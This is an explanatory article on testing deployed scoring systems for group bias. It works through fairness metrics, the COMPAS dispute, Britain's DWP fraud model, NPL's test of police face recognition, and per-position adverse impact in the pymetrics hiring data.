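# Bias Testing of Deployed Algorithms: Finding Where, When and Why Systematic Errors Occur

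## What does a bias test of a deployed algorithm measure?

A bias test of a deployed algorithm measures whether a system already in use makes more errors, or different errors, for some groups of people than for others. Most of these systems score people, such as job applicants, borrowers, patients, benefit claimants or criminal defendants, and somebody then acts on the score. The members of each group usually share a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Every such system makes mistakes, so a tester has to distinguish systematic errors, which recur for an identifiable sort of person, from errors that occur by chance.

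"More errors" can be defined in several precise ways, and the same data can show a large gap under one definition and almost none under another.

### What deployment changes

Developers usually test a system before release, on data they have assembled themselves. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, counts a system as deployed once it is at least partly in operation. It warns that controlled tests before deployment cannot account for what happens in real use.

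Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), for example, uses a machine-learning model to check requests for advances from new claimants of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. The model scores each request for fraud risk and refers the riskiest to a member of staff, who approves or declines them. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, covers requests scored between April 2024 and March 2025. Its data covers the people who applied that year, including fraudsters who misstated their circumstances, rather than a group chosen by developers.

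Deployment also fixes a threshold, the score above which the system acts. During development a model can output probabilities, but a claimant experiences only the yes-or-no decision. Often, more cases exceed the threshold than staff can handle. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) points out that this leads to ad hoc rationing, so the people who get the intervention are no longer the same people the model flagged.

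The people who use a model's output can also introduce bias. Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani, in *Bias and Fairness*, imagine a hiring manager who trusts a screening model when it rates women but often overrides it when it rates men. Hiring would then be biased even if the model were not, and a test of the model's output alone would miss this. DWP tries to limit this kind of bias by not telling its staff the risk rating or that the model made the referral.

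Testers also tend to learn the true outcome late. A tester who wants to know whether a defendant reoffends within two years must wait two years, and if the judge kept the defendant in jail, the tester never learns whether the defendant would have reoffended if released.

### The three records a test needs

A full test needs three records about each person: what the system output, what turned out to be true, and which group the person belongs to.

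A bias test needs output from the deployed version of the algorithm. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* therefore recommends that companies keep their deployed models and the relevant data for later audits. It also compares audits of two hiring vendors. The HireVue auditors read the documentation of one assessment and did not independently analyse data or models. The Pymetrics auditors examined seven models and had access to data and source code. Documentation contains no record of the system's output, and a tester cannot compute error rates without one. A tester who has only outcomes and group membership can compute just each group's base rate, the share of its members who actually have the outcome the algorithm is meant to predict.

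Outcome records are often missing or second-hand. DWP counts a referral as correct if the staff member declined the payment, so "fraud" in its figures means that a staff member judged the request to be fraudulent. A tester with no outcome records can compare how often the system flags each group but cannot check whether the flags are right. If outcomes are recorded only for flagged people, as is normal when nobody investigates the rest, the tester can also work out how often flags are right, but not how many cases the system misses. DWP partly addresses this by sending staff a random sample of requests that the model scored as low risk.

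Group membership is the record that organisations most often have not collected. DWP uses the answers to its optional equality questions only where at least 70% of claimants have responded, and the response rate among claimants whom the model rated high risk was below that. DWP could therefore test only one protected attribute, age, which it can calculate from the date of birth. Without a record of group membership, a tester can compute error rates only for the whole population, unless they guess each person's group from a name or address, which introduces further errors.

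### Five rates from one table

Suppose a system flags people for fraud investigation. It scores 1,000 people in each of two groups. In group A, 500 people have committed fraud, and in group B, 300 have.

| | Group A, flagged | Group A, not flagged | Group B, flagged | Group B, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 300 | 200 | 180 | 120 |
| No fraud | 200 | 300 | 120 | 580 |

All the basic rates come out of these eight numbers:

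- **Base rate**: the share of the group for whom the outcome is true. It is 50% in A and 30% in B.
- **Selection rate**: the share of the group that receives the favourable decision. Here the favourable decision is no investigation, so the rates are 50% and 70%. For a hiring tool that flags people for interview, the flagged share would be the selection rate.
- **True positive rate**: among people who committed fraud, the share flagged. It is 60% in both groups (300 of 500, and 180 of 300). The remaining 40% is the false negative rate.
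- **False positive rate**: among people who did not commit fraud, the share flagged. It is 40% in A (200 of 500) and 17% in B (120 of 700).
- **Precision**: among people flagged, the share who did commit fraud. It is 60% in both groups.

The error rate depends on the denominator. The 120 people wrongly flagged in group B are 17% of the innocent people in that group and 40% of the flagged people. An investigator who opens the flagged people's files finds fraud equally often in both groups and has no reason to suspect a problem. But an innocent member of group A is more than twice as likely to be investigated as an innocent member of group B.

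Which error rate to examine depends on what happens to the people the algorithm flags. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest looking at false positives when the intervention is a punishment, such as refusing bail. When it is help, such as a food subsidy, they suggest looking at false negatives, because the people harmed are those the system misses.

Calibration concerns the score itself, before anyone applies a threshold. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, notes that a calibrated score can still have unequal precision at a given threshold, because the groups' scores above that threshold may be distributed differently. The table shows the opposite case, equal precision without calibration. Flagged people committed fraud equally often in both groups,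 but among people who were not flagged, 40% in A had committed fraud (200 of 500), against 17% in B (120 of 700).

### Why equal precision and equal error rates conflict

The gap in false positive rates is forced by the other numbers. For every correct flag there are (1 − precision) / precision wrong ones, which at 60% precision is two wrong flags for every three right ones. The number of correct flags is the true positive rate times the number of people with the outcome. Dividing the wrong flags by the number of people without the outcome gives the identity that Chouldechova derives, where *p* is the base rate:

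$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \times \text{true positive rate}$$

The false positive rate is 1 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.40 for group A and 3/7 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.17 for group B. Only the first factor, which depends on the base rate, differs. So if base rates differ and precision is equal but imperfect, the groups cannot have both the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. Error rates can be made to match, but precision then becomes unequal. Raising group B's false positive rate to 40% would produce 280 wrong flags alongside the 180 correct ones. Precision in group B would fall to 39%, and investigators would soon learn to discount flags on that group.

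Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a corresponding result for scores. Their three conditions are calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups among people with the outcome, and equal average scores across groups among people without it. A score can meet all three only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and it can approximately meet them only if one of those cases approximately holds. The proof does not depend on how the score was produced, so it applies to a panel of human experts as much as to software.

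A newer paper, *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026), shows how large the conflict must be. For any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, it adds up the score's miscalibration between groups and its imbalance in errors, giving more weight to places where both groups are well represented. The total always equals the score's mean squared error times a measure of how differently the groups are distributed over the outcomes. That measure is one group's share of the people with the outcome minus its share of the people without it.

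This holds in the worked example. If flagged people get a score of 0.6 and everyone else gets 0.267, the actual fraud rate among all unflagged people, the mean squared error is 0.213. Group A makes up 62.5% of the people who committed fraud and 41.7% of those who did not, a difference of 0.208. Multiplying this difference by the mean squared error gives 0.044. A quarter of that comes from the unequal false positive rates and the rest from the miscalibration among unflagged people. Adjusting the system without changing its accuracy can only shift the amount between these two sources, whereas a more accurate score reduces it. Because the terms in the sum are signed, gaps in opposite directions can cancel in the total even though they still affect people.

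### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known dispute over these measures concerns COMPAS, a commercial score from 1 to 10 for the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica tested it in Broward County, Florida, where the court system used it mainly to decide on release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters assembled records of output, outcome and race. For the output, they obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request. For the outcome, they looked for a new arrest within two years by matching names and birth dates to court records (a check of 400 cases found wrong matches in 3.75%). For race, they used the sheriff's office's classifications. They treated a score of 5 or more as a flag.

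| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica compared false positive rates and reported bias against Black defendants, while the vendor, Northpointe (now Equivant), compared precision and reported none. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* criticises ProPublica for choosing statistics that ignore the different base rates. Both sides used data from the same county, and the identity above shows how both could be right about their own measure. With base rates of 51% and 39% and roughly equal precision, some imbalance in the error rates had to appear. When ProPublica flagged only scores of 8 or more, the ratio between the false positive rates grew from about two to three, which contradicts some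 critics' suggestion that the imbalance was an artefact of a low threshold.

Base rates explain the gap but don't make it harmless. Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing rule in which everyone rated high risk gets the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between the groups is then the difference in false positive rates times the range of penalties. If the range ran from zero to ten months, ProPublica's figures would imply that Black defendants in this group would serve about two months more on average than white defendants. A defendant who will not reoffend therefore has more reason to care about the false positive rate than about calibration, though a judge has good reason to care about calibration when interpreting a score of 8.

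Precision changes with the base rate even when the system's ability to tell people apart stays the same. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in applying the two-year cut-off had left too many reoffenders in ProPublica's file. Correcting it lowered the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, which changed precision substantially but barely changed the false positive and false negative rates. Precision falls much further when the outcome is rare. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS flagged reoffenders at 1.94 times the rate of non-reoffenders. If only 5% of defendants went on to do the thing predicted, a flag with that ratio would be right about 9% of the time. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) gives 2–5% as the typical range for violent re-arrest before trial, and shows that rescaling the scores cannot help because it doesn't change how defendants are ranked.

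A deeper objection, made by Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, is that rearrest data magnify racial disparities in the justice system instead of reflecting actual risk. They also argue that there are no reliable figures on who commits crimes, as opposed to who gets arrested. If they are right, differences in policing explain some of the gap between 51% and 39%. The objection casts doubt on ProPublica's false positive rates and at least as much on the vendor's defence, because precision and calibration measured against arrests show only that the score predicts arrests equally well across groups.

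### From a measured gap to a verdict

Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and whether DWP's fraud model appears biased depends on the statistic used. The model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals. Staff upheld referrals of non-UK nationals about as often as those of UK nationals (0.97 times, a difference within chance), so there is no gap in precision. But if at least the same share of their referrals was wrong, non-UK nationals also received at least 2.27 times as many mistaken referrals per request.

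DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination", citing the fact that a person decides every case and that the median delay was one day for requests that staff went on to approve. It also said it would retrain the model. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* describes the same system as "riddled with algorithmic bias".

DWP's rule for interpreting its own results is open to question. It treats a result as good when the referral ratio and the precision ratio are both above 1 or both below 1. Couples were 0.83 times as likely as single claimants to be referred, and their referrals were correct only 0.24 times as often. Both ratios are below 1, so couples passed, even though a referral of a couple was more likely to be a mistake.

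Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal DWP analysis of February 2024 listed nationality among the protected characteristics it had examined. The 2025 assessment says that nationality is not a protected characteristic under the Equality Act 2010, even though the Act's definition of race includes it. In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed its inquiry into the model with no further action. According to IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), classified material from DWP satisfied the IMA that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. That is compatible with the ratio of 2.27, because a model with no nationality field can still refer non-UK nationals more than twice as often if the features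 it does use are more common among their requests.

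## How is an error rate compared between known groups?

DWP worked out its ratio of 2.27 from live claims, where the only evidence of fraud was a staff member's judgement. The outcome is more certain in face recognition, because a tester who recruits the people and takes their photographs knows whether any two show the same person.

Buolamwini and Gebru drew wide attention to such comparisons with *Gender Shades* (2018). They used 1,270 pictures of parliamentarians from six countries to test three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs got at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men wrong, but as many as 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Police software instead compares a face with a database of known people, so it can make the more serious mistake of suggesting the wrong person.

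*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measures how often that happens with the Cognitec software that British police use to search the Police National Database. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned the test from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the country's measurement institute. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, typically a still from CCTV or a phone, and the software returns the most similar faces among about 19 million custody photographs, each with a similarity score.

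### The unit and the population

The unit in NPL's test is one search. NPL used 3,914 photographs of 401 people, nearly ten per person. The Metropolitan Police had recruited these people in 2022 from acting and extras agencies and from its youth cadets. The photographs were custody-style portraits, smartphone pictures like those officers take on the street, casual camera shots and selfies. Sixty people described themselves as Black women, 51 as Black men, 53 as Asian women, 45 as Asian men, 82 as White women and 86 as White men.

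NPL tested whether the software finds people who are on file by putting one custody-style portrait of each person into a reference database and searching with the other 3,513 photographs. NPL tested what the software does with people who are not on file by searching with all 3,914 photographs, each time leaving that person's portrait out of the database, so that any match was a mistake. The rest of the database was about 180,000 real custody photographs, roughly 30,000 for each sex in each of the three ethnic groups.

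This population differs from the one police search for. The test photographs were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and none came from CCTV. NPL warns that scores shift with image quality, so a threshold that suits these photographs may not suit a blurred still. The test database was also deliberately balanced across six groups. In NPL's arrest figures, Black women make up about 1% of the people in these groups and White men 69%. If the national database has a similar mix, it holds around six times as many photographs of Black women as the test did, but more than 400 times as many of White men. Each additional photograph adds another chance of a lookalike, so false positive rates in real searches should be higher than in the test at the same threshold, and the gap between those two groups could be quite different.

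### Two denominators

In NPL's test, the true positive rate is the share of the 3,513 searches for people on file that returned the right person. The false positive rate is the share of the 3,914 searches for people not on file that returned anyone.

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, so no group could be doing noticeably worse than another on this measure. But software with no threshold always returns its closest candidates, so every search for someone not on file produces a list of wrong people. A tester who looked only at how often the right person ranked first would miss these errors and think the software nearly perfect.

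A comparison can also depend on which cases are counted in the denominator. The software could not process one photograph of a Black man. NPL counted this as a search that returned nobody, which lowered the true positive rate. Excluding such cases would make the software look more accurate than it is for any group whose photographs it often fails to process.

In live use, disputes over the denominator are common because nobody knows how many of the people scanned are on file. The news site Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026) mentions a trial in Western Australia in which police cameras scanned 1.38 million faces, with 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated the error rate. Measured against all faces scanned, the nine incorrect alerts give a rate of about one in 153,000, which describes the risk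 to a passer-by. If the 122 arrests were the only correct alerts, the same nine are 7% of all alerts, which describes how much an officer should trust an alert.

### The threshold as a source of gaps

NPL published its results at five thresholds:

| Threshold | True positive rate, everyone | False positive rate, everyone | False positive rate, Black women | False positive rate, White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
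| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.9, there were no false positives. At 0.8, the false positive rate was 0.04% for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. Among Black subjects, it was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. The rate was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

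The software and the photographs are the same in every row, so changing the threshold alone widens the gap from zero to 63 percentage points. Black women at a threshold of 0.80 have about the same false positive rate as White men at 0.70 (9.9% and 8.4%), and the same is true at 0.85 and 0.75 (1.2% and 1.6%). This suggests that the best wrong match for a Black woman tends to score about 0.1 higher than the best wrong match for a White man. That difference affects the false positive rates only when the threshold falls within the range of these scores.

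A high threshold makes the software miss more people who are on file, and it misses some groups more than others. Of these five settings, 0.9 was the only one with no false positives, but it had the largest gap in missed matches. At that setting the software found 97.9% of Asian subjects who were on file, 91.3% of White subjects and 86.9% of Black subjects. For Black men the rate was 83.0%. At 0.8 this gap had closed, and the rate for Black subjects (99.2%) was slightly higher than for White subjects (98.7%).

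### How much of a gap could be chance?

A different 401 people would have produced somewhat different rates. The standard error estimates how far a rate would typically move from one such set of people to another. At 0.8 it was 2.6 percentage points for Black women and 0.3 for Black men. To compare two groups, NPL used Welch's t-test, which divides the gap by its own standard error:

$$t = \frac{\text{rate}_1 - \text{rate}_2}{\sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2}} = \frac{9.9 - 0.4}{\sqrt{2.6^2 + 0.3^2}} \approx 3.6$$

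If the true error rates were equal, a gap this many standard errors wide would turn up less than once in a thousand tests. That probability is the p-value, and NPL, like most testers, calls a gap statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, as this one is. A 95% confidence interval is usually more informative, because it gives the range of gaps that fit the data. It extends about two standard errors either side of the measured gap, so the gap between Black women and Black men is somewhere between 4 and 15 points.

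The standard error is right only if the tester counts independent observations, and ten photographs of one woman are not independent. If her face resembles someone in the database, several of her photographs will probably match that person. If a tester treated all 3,914 searches as separate trials, the overall false positive rate of 2.7% would have a standard error of 0.26 percentage points. NPL reports 0.5, which is consistent with averaging each person's searches before comparing people. The gap between women (3.8%) and men (1.5%) has a p-value of 0.025, which is only moderately strong evidence. Counting every photograph as a separate trial would have given a p-value below 0.00001.

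A ratio of error rates can also be unreliable when there are few people in the test. The false positive rate was 5.5% for Black subjects and 0.04% for White subjects, a ratio of almost 140. But the White rate equals its standard error, which happens when one person accounts for all of a group's errors. The numbers are consistent with one false match among about 15 photographs of one White woman. If that photograph had not matched, the ratio would be infinite, but the difference would still be about 5.5 percentage points, so the difference is much safer to quote.

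NPL's criteria for calling a system equitable are weaker than they seem. One is that the variation between groups is not statistically significant. At 0.9, the software found 90.1% of Black women who were on file and 83.0% of Black men, with a p-value of 0.051. This difference is not statistically significant, but the data are consistent with a gap anywhere from zero to about 14 points. A smaller test would find fewer significant differences, so a vendor could improve its chances of passing by recruiting fewer people. To show that two groups are treated alike, a tester should state the largest acceptable gap in advance, then show that the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that limit.

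NPL also chose the thresholds for its significance tests partly because the groups visibly differed at those thresholds. This makes a significant result more likely, as does running many comparisons without a correction. The main gaps in false positives by ethnicity have p-values below 0.001 and would probably still be significant after accounting for both problems. The true positive gap between White and Black subjects has a p-value of 0.033 and might not be.

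### What zero false positives can prove

No false positives in 3,914 searches sounds like proof that the software is safe at 0.9. The formula for the standard error is useless here, since it gives zero when there are no errors. Instead, a tester can ask how high the true rate could be and still produce a clean result by luck at least 5% of the time. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

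$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the 3,914 searches were independent, the true rate could be as high as 0.08%, or one in 1,300. But the searches came from 401 people. In the worst case, all of a person's photographs give the same result, so the test amounts to 401 trials and the upper limit rises to 0.75%.

The limit is much looser for a single group. The 60 Black women contributed roughly 590 searches. Their actual false positive rate at 0.9 could be up to 0.5% if every photograph were independent, and up to 5% if each woman counted only once. Their standard error at 0.8 suggests that the 590 searches carried about as much information as 130 independent ones. If that also holds at 0.9, the limit is a little over 2%. So the test can't rule out that one Black woman in 50 would get a false match at 0.9, where NPL saw none, although the pattern at lower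 thresholds suggests the rate would be lower than that in a database of the same size.

Database size matters as much as the number of people. NPL's result applies to a database of 180,000 photographs, and the national database has over 100 times as many.

### Who bears the error

In many bias tests the person scored is the one harmed, but a false match in a police search harms someone else. The person in the picture is not on file and is not harmed, while someone whose old custody photograph looks similar may become a suspect. Most wrong candidates belong to the same group as the person in the picture, so searches for Black women who are not on file mainly put other Black women at risk.

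The burden therefore depends on whom the police search for as well as on the software. NPL estimated this by reweighting its searches to match arrest figures, using a threshold of 0.7:

| Group | Share of arrests | Share of wrong top candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 29% |

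When NPL searched equally often for all six groups, Black women made up 37% of the wrong top candidates. With searches in proportion to arrests, this fell to 9%. NPL concludes that the mix of people searched for can affect fairness more than the algorithm does. That is true of the change from 37% to 9%, but Black women are still nine times as common among the wrong candidates as among people arrested, and the software accounts for that. (NPL kept the balanced database in this calculation, so the shares in real use will differ.)

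The mix of people scanned may itself be skewed. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026) reports on another kind of search, in which an officer photographs someone with a phone to check who they are. South Wales Police scanned 271 people this way in 2025, and 24% of them were ethnic minority people, who make up 7% of the area's population and 11% of those arrested. They were scanned about four times as often per resident as everyone else, and about two and a half times as often per arrest. Even an algorithm with the same error rates for all groups would produce more errors per head for the groups that officers scan more often.

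Missed matches harm different people, mostly the victims of crimes that stay unsolved. But police also use these searches to identify missing and dead people, and in those cases a missed match harms the person the software fails to find.

### The threshold police chose

Police leaders had to choose between these errors in autumn 2024. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) describes internal documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. The council learned of NPL's draft findings that September and ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match dropped from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order a month later. According to DESIblitz, the police lead for the database said that the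 reversal "was not taken lightly" and was meant to protect the public from people who could cause harm.

The drop is hard to interpret without outcomes. On NPL's photographs, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 loses only 7% of the correct matches, but in practice the police lost three-quarters of their results. Either most of the lost results were wrong and the higher threshold rightly removed them, or real crime-scene pictures are so poor that correct matches also score low. Following up a random sample of the lost matches would show which explanation is closer to the truth.

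The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the reporters which threshold the police use. However, the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test says that at the police's operational setting, the software finds a person who is on file in over 99% of searches. In NPL's table, that rate is 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80, so the police's setting is probably 0.8 or lower. At those thresholds, around 10% or more of the test searches for Black women who were not on file returned somebody else.

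Ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024, according to a government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, but the Home Office did not publish the test until December 2025. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had found out only the week before. ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this "disappointing", given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and police. Essex Police, by contrast, paused its live face recognition after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks, according to ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

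The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from the vendor Idemia, and NPL has tested this one too. A spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that it "has no statistically significant bias". The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that test claims only that the algorithm is highly accurate and shows no significant demographic variation at some settings, and it gives no error rates. The Cognitec software also had settings without significant demographic variation in false positives, but police returned to a lower setting because its results were more useful to them. Whether the replacement is an improvement depends on how many true matches it keeps at the setting where the groups' error rates are close, and on whether forces use that setting.

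### What happens after the match

NPL tested only the algorithm. The Home Office defends the system by pointing to the human checks that follow, in which a trained operator compares the faces and an investigator then looks for other evidence. If both checks work equally well for every group, they remove many false matches, but the proportional gap between groups stays the same among the false matches that remain.

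In November 2026 the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, reported on how these checks work. According to Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian's coverage, some investigators did not know that a match is intelligence rather than evidence, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Inspectors also found that officers had submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. The algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

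CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face comparison software, cites the inspectorate's count of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. That is far above the 14% under the raised threshold, which suggests that forces had not returned to that threshold. CaraComp also notes that police do not always log their use of the software. Without a log, nobody can count how many wrong matches human reviewers accepted or compare those errors between groups. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to the documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, but it was not known how many people police had questioned after a wrong match.

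### Other tests and other measures

Other companies' face recognition products show demographic gaps too. NIST, the US standards agency, tests these products on a continuing basis. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the leading products changed order in the latest results but the gaps persisted. These tests are "one to one", meaning that the software judges whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate. A false match is much less likely in a single comparison than in a search through 180,000 faces, so NIST's rates are not comparable with NPL's.

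CaraComp also cites a Federation of American Scientists article on the top-performing system as of March 2025. That system's false positive rate for West African women older than 65 was 358 times its rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. High overall accuracy therefore does not remove relative gaps, but this ratio compares two groups at opposite extremes and leaves out the underlying rates. If the men's rate were one in a million, the women's would be about one in 2,800, but if the men's were one in a thousand, the women's would be more than one in three.

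A certifier who has to issue a pass or a fail must decide which measure of the gap to use. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) describes research in which the testing company Fime and academic partners concluded that no single fairness metric can reliably assess demographic bias in these systems. In NPL's figures, for example, lowering the threshold from 0.75 to 0.70 makes the system fairer by one measure and less fair by another. The ratio of the false positive rate for Black women to that for White men falls from 24 to 8.5, but the difference between the two rates grows from 37 to 63 percentage points. The lower threshold is clearly worse for the people whose photographs come up, because the software now returns a wrong person in 72% of searches for Black women who are not on file, up from 39%.

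## Can an overall figure hide a gap?

NPL tested all its volunteers with the same software and database, so one rate per group described the results well. But one company's hiring software may screen applicants for hundreds of jobs at dozens of employers. A tester then has to choose between calculating one rate per group across all jobs and a separate rate for each job, and the two methods can give opposite results.

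Suppose a vendor's software screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job:

| | White applicants | White applicants selected | Black applicants | Black applicants selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 200 | 120 (60%) | 800 | 480 (60%) |
| Finance | 800 | 400 (50%) | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| Both jobs | 1,000 | 520 (52%) | 1,000 | 540 (54%) |

The usual measure in hiring is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. For Black applicants to the finance job, it is 30/50, or 0.6. When the jobs are pooled, Black applicants are the most selected group and White applicants have a ratio of 0.96, so a tester who saw only the bottom row would find a trivial gap in the wrong direction.

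### How the gap disappears

A group's pooled rate is the average of its rates in each job, weighted by the share of its members who applied to each. Four-fifths of the Black applicants chose the warehouse, which selects a higher share of its applicants, and four-fifths of the White applicants chose finance. Statisticians call the resulting reversal Simpson's paradox. If Black applicants had split between the jobs as White applicants did, and their own selection rate in each job had stayed the same, the software would have selected 36% of them (0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30%), compared with 52% of White applicants.

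Pooling can also create a gap. If the warehouse selected 60% of applicants from each group and finance selected 30%, the pooled rates would be 36% for White applicants and 54% for Black applicants. That is a ratio of 0.67, even though both groups had the same selection rate within each job.

Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) imagine software that recommends only men for jobs as doctors and only women for jobs as nurses. Its overall selection rates for men and women could be identical. Gaps in error rates can cancel out in the same way, and so can gaps at different sites or employers when their results are pooled.

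### The four-fifths rule

In 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, set the usual US standard in its Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the four-fifths rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers and could be due to chance.

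Bommasani and colleagues therefore require two things before they report adverse impact: a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant difference. Like NPL's t-test, their significance test divides the gap, here between selection rates *s*₁ and *s*₂, by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants and *p̂* is the selection rate of the two groups combined. The gap counts as significant if *z* is at least 1.96. In the finance job *p̂* is 46% and *z* is 5.1, so the job meets both conditions. With a twentieth as many applicants (20 of 40 White and 3 of 10 Black applicants selected), the ratio would still be 0.6, but *z* would be only 1.1.

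A selection procedure with adverse impact may still be legal if the employer can show that it is a valid way to choose people for the job.

The guidelines treat each job's selection process separately but allow results to be pooled across its stages. If the whole process has no adverse impact, the agencies usually will not examine each stage. Screening software that rejects too many Black applicants can therefore escape scrutiny if later interviews favour the Black applicants who remain, even though those interviews do not help the applicants the software rejected.

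The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US executive branch on the law, concluded in June that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal statute on job discrimination. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 that would withdraw them from January 2027. Private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring adverse impact claims under the statute. The Justice Department adds that, under the June opinion, plaintiffs must show that a specific hiring practice directly caused the unequal outcomes. A figure pooled across many employers could hardly show this, so evidence about individual jobs would matter more if courts adopted the opinion's view.

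### Four million applications to one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, a vendor whose software screens applicants by how they play online games. The games measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in the pymetrics database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted scores above 0.5 as a recommendation. Employers typically reject the rest without human review.

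The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Pymetrics had no veto over the research.

The company's own researchers had earlier published selection rates pooled across all positions and found no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny under US standards. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data. The lowest rate among the four largest racial groups was 52.5%, for Black applicants, and the highest was 58.3%, for White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. They then tested each position separately:

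| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

These counts use the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the share of false alarms when a tester checks hundreds of positions. Without it, the number of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants rises from 82 to 136.

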